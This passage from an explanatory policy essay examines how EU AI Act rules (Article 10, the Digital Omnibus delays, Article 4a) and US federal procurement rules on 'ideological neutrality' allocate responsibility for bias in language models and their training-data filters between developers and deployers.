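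They make an exception for clear and serious faults, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. Otherwise, they want suppliers to pay for research into which biases survive pretraining and fine-tuning, and to disclose who is using their models and for what. If a tenant-screening service discriminates, the cause could be the model, the service's changes to it or an unintended use. Without a record of who supplied what, the supplier and the deployer can each blame the other, and nobody fixes the problem. A record would also show where many employers rely on the same model and might all be rejecting the same people.

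Raman and colleagues ask more of deployers because they are closer to the people affected. Deployers should find out which social groups their users belong to, explain how the system stores and uses personal information, and report what they use the system for. They should also test it in several ways, because each kind of test misses something. The recruitment firm could run its sorter on past applications before release, then bring in outside auditors and compare results for real applicants afterwards. Complaints alone would reveal little, since a rejected surgeon rarely knows a program misread her CV.

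These duties are all procedural. Raman and colleagues set no limit on how far results may differ between groups, because they don't think one limit could suit every use. A company could therefore collect all the information they ask for and change nothing. They accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability unless people also have a way to seek redress, and that heavy paperwork would favour large companies over small ones.

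They don't ask developers to disclose pretraining data or fine-tuning methods, which companies often treat as trade secrets and which outsiders don't yet know how to interpret. That seems too cautious for filters. A hospital that transcribes what patients say might well have no use for a list of trillions of tokens, but if it knew that a filter had removed far more text in one dialect than in another, it could test the model on that dialect, choose a different model or collect recordings of its own.

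### Europe's rules for high-risk uses

Raman and colleagues want regulators to consider how severe a harm is, who suffers it, whether people can avoid the system and how widely companies use it, as well as how much computing power went into the model. Software that allocates organs for transplant may need very little computing power and still decide who lives. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly follows this approach. Its list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications, deciding university admissions and scoring people's credit. The Act also covers AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices.

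The Act places most duties on the "provider", meaning whoever puts a system on the market under its own name. If a firm builds a CV sorter on another company's model and sells the sorter, the firm is the sorter's provider and an employer who buys it is the deployer.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Providers must look for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. They must also consider where and in what circumstances people will use the system. A CV sorter that works well in Ireland may therefore need different data before its provider can sell it in Portugal.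 The law leaves the provider to work out what each context requires.

Article 10 is less clear about how far back in a model's history it applies. When a provider develops a system without training a model, the article covers only the data used for testing. This limit might apply to a firm that adapts another company's model only by writing prompts. But the other company's pretraining might instead count as part of the system's development, which would make the firm responsible for data it has never seen.

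None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before the duties were due to begin.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, admissions and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
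| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market on those dates are generally exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. A CV sorter that a firm starts selling to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 10 for years. Discrimination and data protection law already apply to such systems, but they don't include Article 10's detailed rules on checking training data.

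### Separate duties for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus left the main ones unchanged. They must keep documentation for regulators on how they obtained, selected and filtered their data, including any methods they used to detect bias. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version, which covers the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it. Developers must also publish a summary of what they trained on, but a deployer may learn little from it, as with Meta's summary for Muse Spark.

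These duties don't require a developer to remove toxic text or balance its data. The developer of a free, open-source model doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". The deployer of an exempt model may need the documentation most, because it often has to do the correction itself.

Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. But the draft code of practice that Raman and colleagues examined focused more on serious incidents and malfunctions than on the combined effect of many slightly biased answers.

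The Digital Omnibus sets a common minimum for some outputs. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't meant to produce such images but foreseeably can, its provider must have adequate safeguards. The European Union lists data cleaning as one possible safeguard, along with refusal training, output filters and limits on use. The case for filtering before training is strongest for this material, but the law specifies the result and lets the provider decide at what stage to act. The Omnibus also allows for authorised safety testing where national law allows it, whereas Kale and colleagues found that American testers risk committing a crime.

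### Using sensitive data to find bias

A firm can't check whether its CV sorter treats ethnic groups equally without knowing or estimating which applicants belong to which group. European data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't on that list, so the firm can compare results for male and female surgeons under the ordinary rules.

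The original AI Act made an exception for bias checks, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer could therefore test a sorter it had bought, and a developer could test a base model. Companies can use the exception now, before the high-risk duties begin.

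A company may use sensitive data only if no other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would do. It must protect the data, control who sees it and record why the data was necessary. In January 2026, EU data protection authorities asked for a narrow exception with strong safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

Two of the conditions make it harder for developers and deployers to work together. A company can't share the sensitive data with anyone else, so an employer that finds a bias can give the developer its overall results but not the records behind them. The employer must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias. If the developer then releases a new version of the model, the employer may have to collect the data again to check whether the bias has returned.

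Article 4a allows companies outside the high-risk rules to collect the data but does not require them to. A company that would prefer not to know about a bias can therefore leave the data uncollected. Some people also have good reason not to provide it. Raman and colleagues point out that a record of someone's immigration status or sexuality could expose that person to surveillance, and they suggest keeping such data separate from a company's other records.

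### The US government's standard of neutrality

In the United States, the main federal rules on bias in language models apply to government purchases. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

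Trump's broad definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent race or sex, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer that trained its model to describe half of chief executives as women might therefore break the rule, while one whose model repeated the web's mostly male examples probably wouldn't. Bender and colleagues would call the second model biased, because they don't accept the web's proportions as neutral.

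The two sides agree about some failures. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures, which resembles the Gemini failure that Wang and colleagues criticised. But Wang and colleagues count support for affirmative action as the correct answer to one of their questions, and an agency following the order could well consider that answer ideological.

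Under the neutrality principle, developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a word list that accidentally removes more text about women than about men would not break the rule. A developer can also comply by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), its specifications or its test results. Agencies should avoid asking for the model's weights where they can.

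As head of the White House budget office, Vought (2025) turned the order into guidance for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. His version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". The guidance applies one standard to every language model an agency buys, whatever its use, but the amount of documentation and scrutiny can vary. A chatbot for the public may need more scrutiny than an internal tool, and truthfulness matters more than neutrality in a program that summarises cyberattacks. The guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

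Under the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a contractor may have to test for political and demographic bias and correct, at no extra cost, any serious, systematic bias that the department finds. If the contractor doesn't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The executive order makes the contractor pay for removing a model when an agency cancels a contract for this reason. Contractors will presumably raise their prices to cover these risks, so taxpayers may still bear part of the cost.

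Agencies were still putting the rules into practice in late 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Pentagon made compliance mandatory but gave its buyers templates they could adapt to the purpose and risk of each purchase. Hickok (2026) criticised Vought's guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that suppliers including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a draft contract clause for government purchases. The disputed parts included the neutrality principles.

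A standard like this is a poor basis for filtering pretraining data. A new president could replace the order in a day, long before a developer could train a new base model. Other governments may also want something different. Vought's guidance lets agencies ask what a developer changed to satisfy foreign regulators, which could include corrections made for the European market. A developer that sells in both places has good reason to make such corrections in system prompts and later training, where it can vary them.

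### What a deployer needs to act on a known bias

A developer's documentation may warn that its model tends to associate surgeons with men, but the recruitment firm needs more than that to act on the warning. The table lists what else would help and how far the European and American rules provide it.

| What the firm needs | What it could do with it | EU AI Act | US federal purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
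| Bias test results, with the groups and methods used | Repeat the tests on its own sorter | Known limitations, if the firm turns an existing system into a high-risk one | Results and methods, if the agency asks |
| The filters used and what they removed | Add missing examples or choose another model | A general account of how the developer curated the data | Usually a summary of training |
| Corrections already in the model | Check that fine-tuning hasn't undone them | No specific requirement | System prompts and output filters, if the agency asks |
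| Notice of changes to the model | Test the sorter again | Up-to-date documentation | Advance written notice in Energy Department contracts |
| Access for testing | Find where the bias enters | Targeted access, if the firm turns an existing system into a high-risk one | Evaluation tools, if the agency asks |

The American column describes what federal agencies can obtain. A private recruitment firm gets only what the developer publishes or agrees to provide. Agencies often buy through resellers, and Vought acknowledges that they then depend on the original developer's cooperation. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a clause from the government's purchasing agency, in force since 19 October 2026, requires contractors to supply guidance and technical help when compliance depends on how someone sets up the model. The clause is mainly meant to protect government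 data.

The European handover rule has a large exception. If a firm turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider, and the original provider must give it technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A company could therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use. A firm that changed the system anyway would take on the provider's responsibilities without any right to that help.

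When a firm builds a high-risk system on a model that another company supplies, the two must agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It's hard to see how this will work for a model that thousands of firms download without contacting its developer. A small firm will probably have to accept standard terms, while a large bank can negotiate its own.

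The most serious omission in the European and American rules is that neither clearly requires a developer to tell deployers how much text its filters removed from each dialect or about each social group. A deployer can test the finished model for gaps, but without the original data it can't measure what the filters removed.
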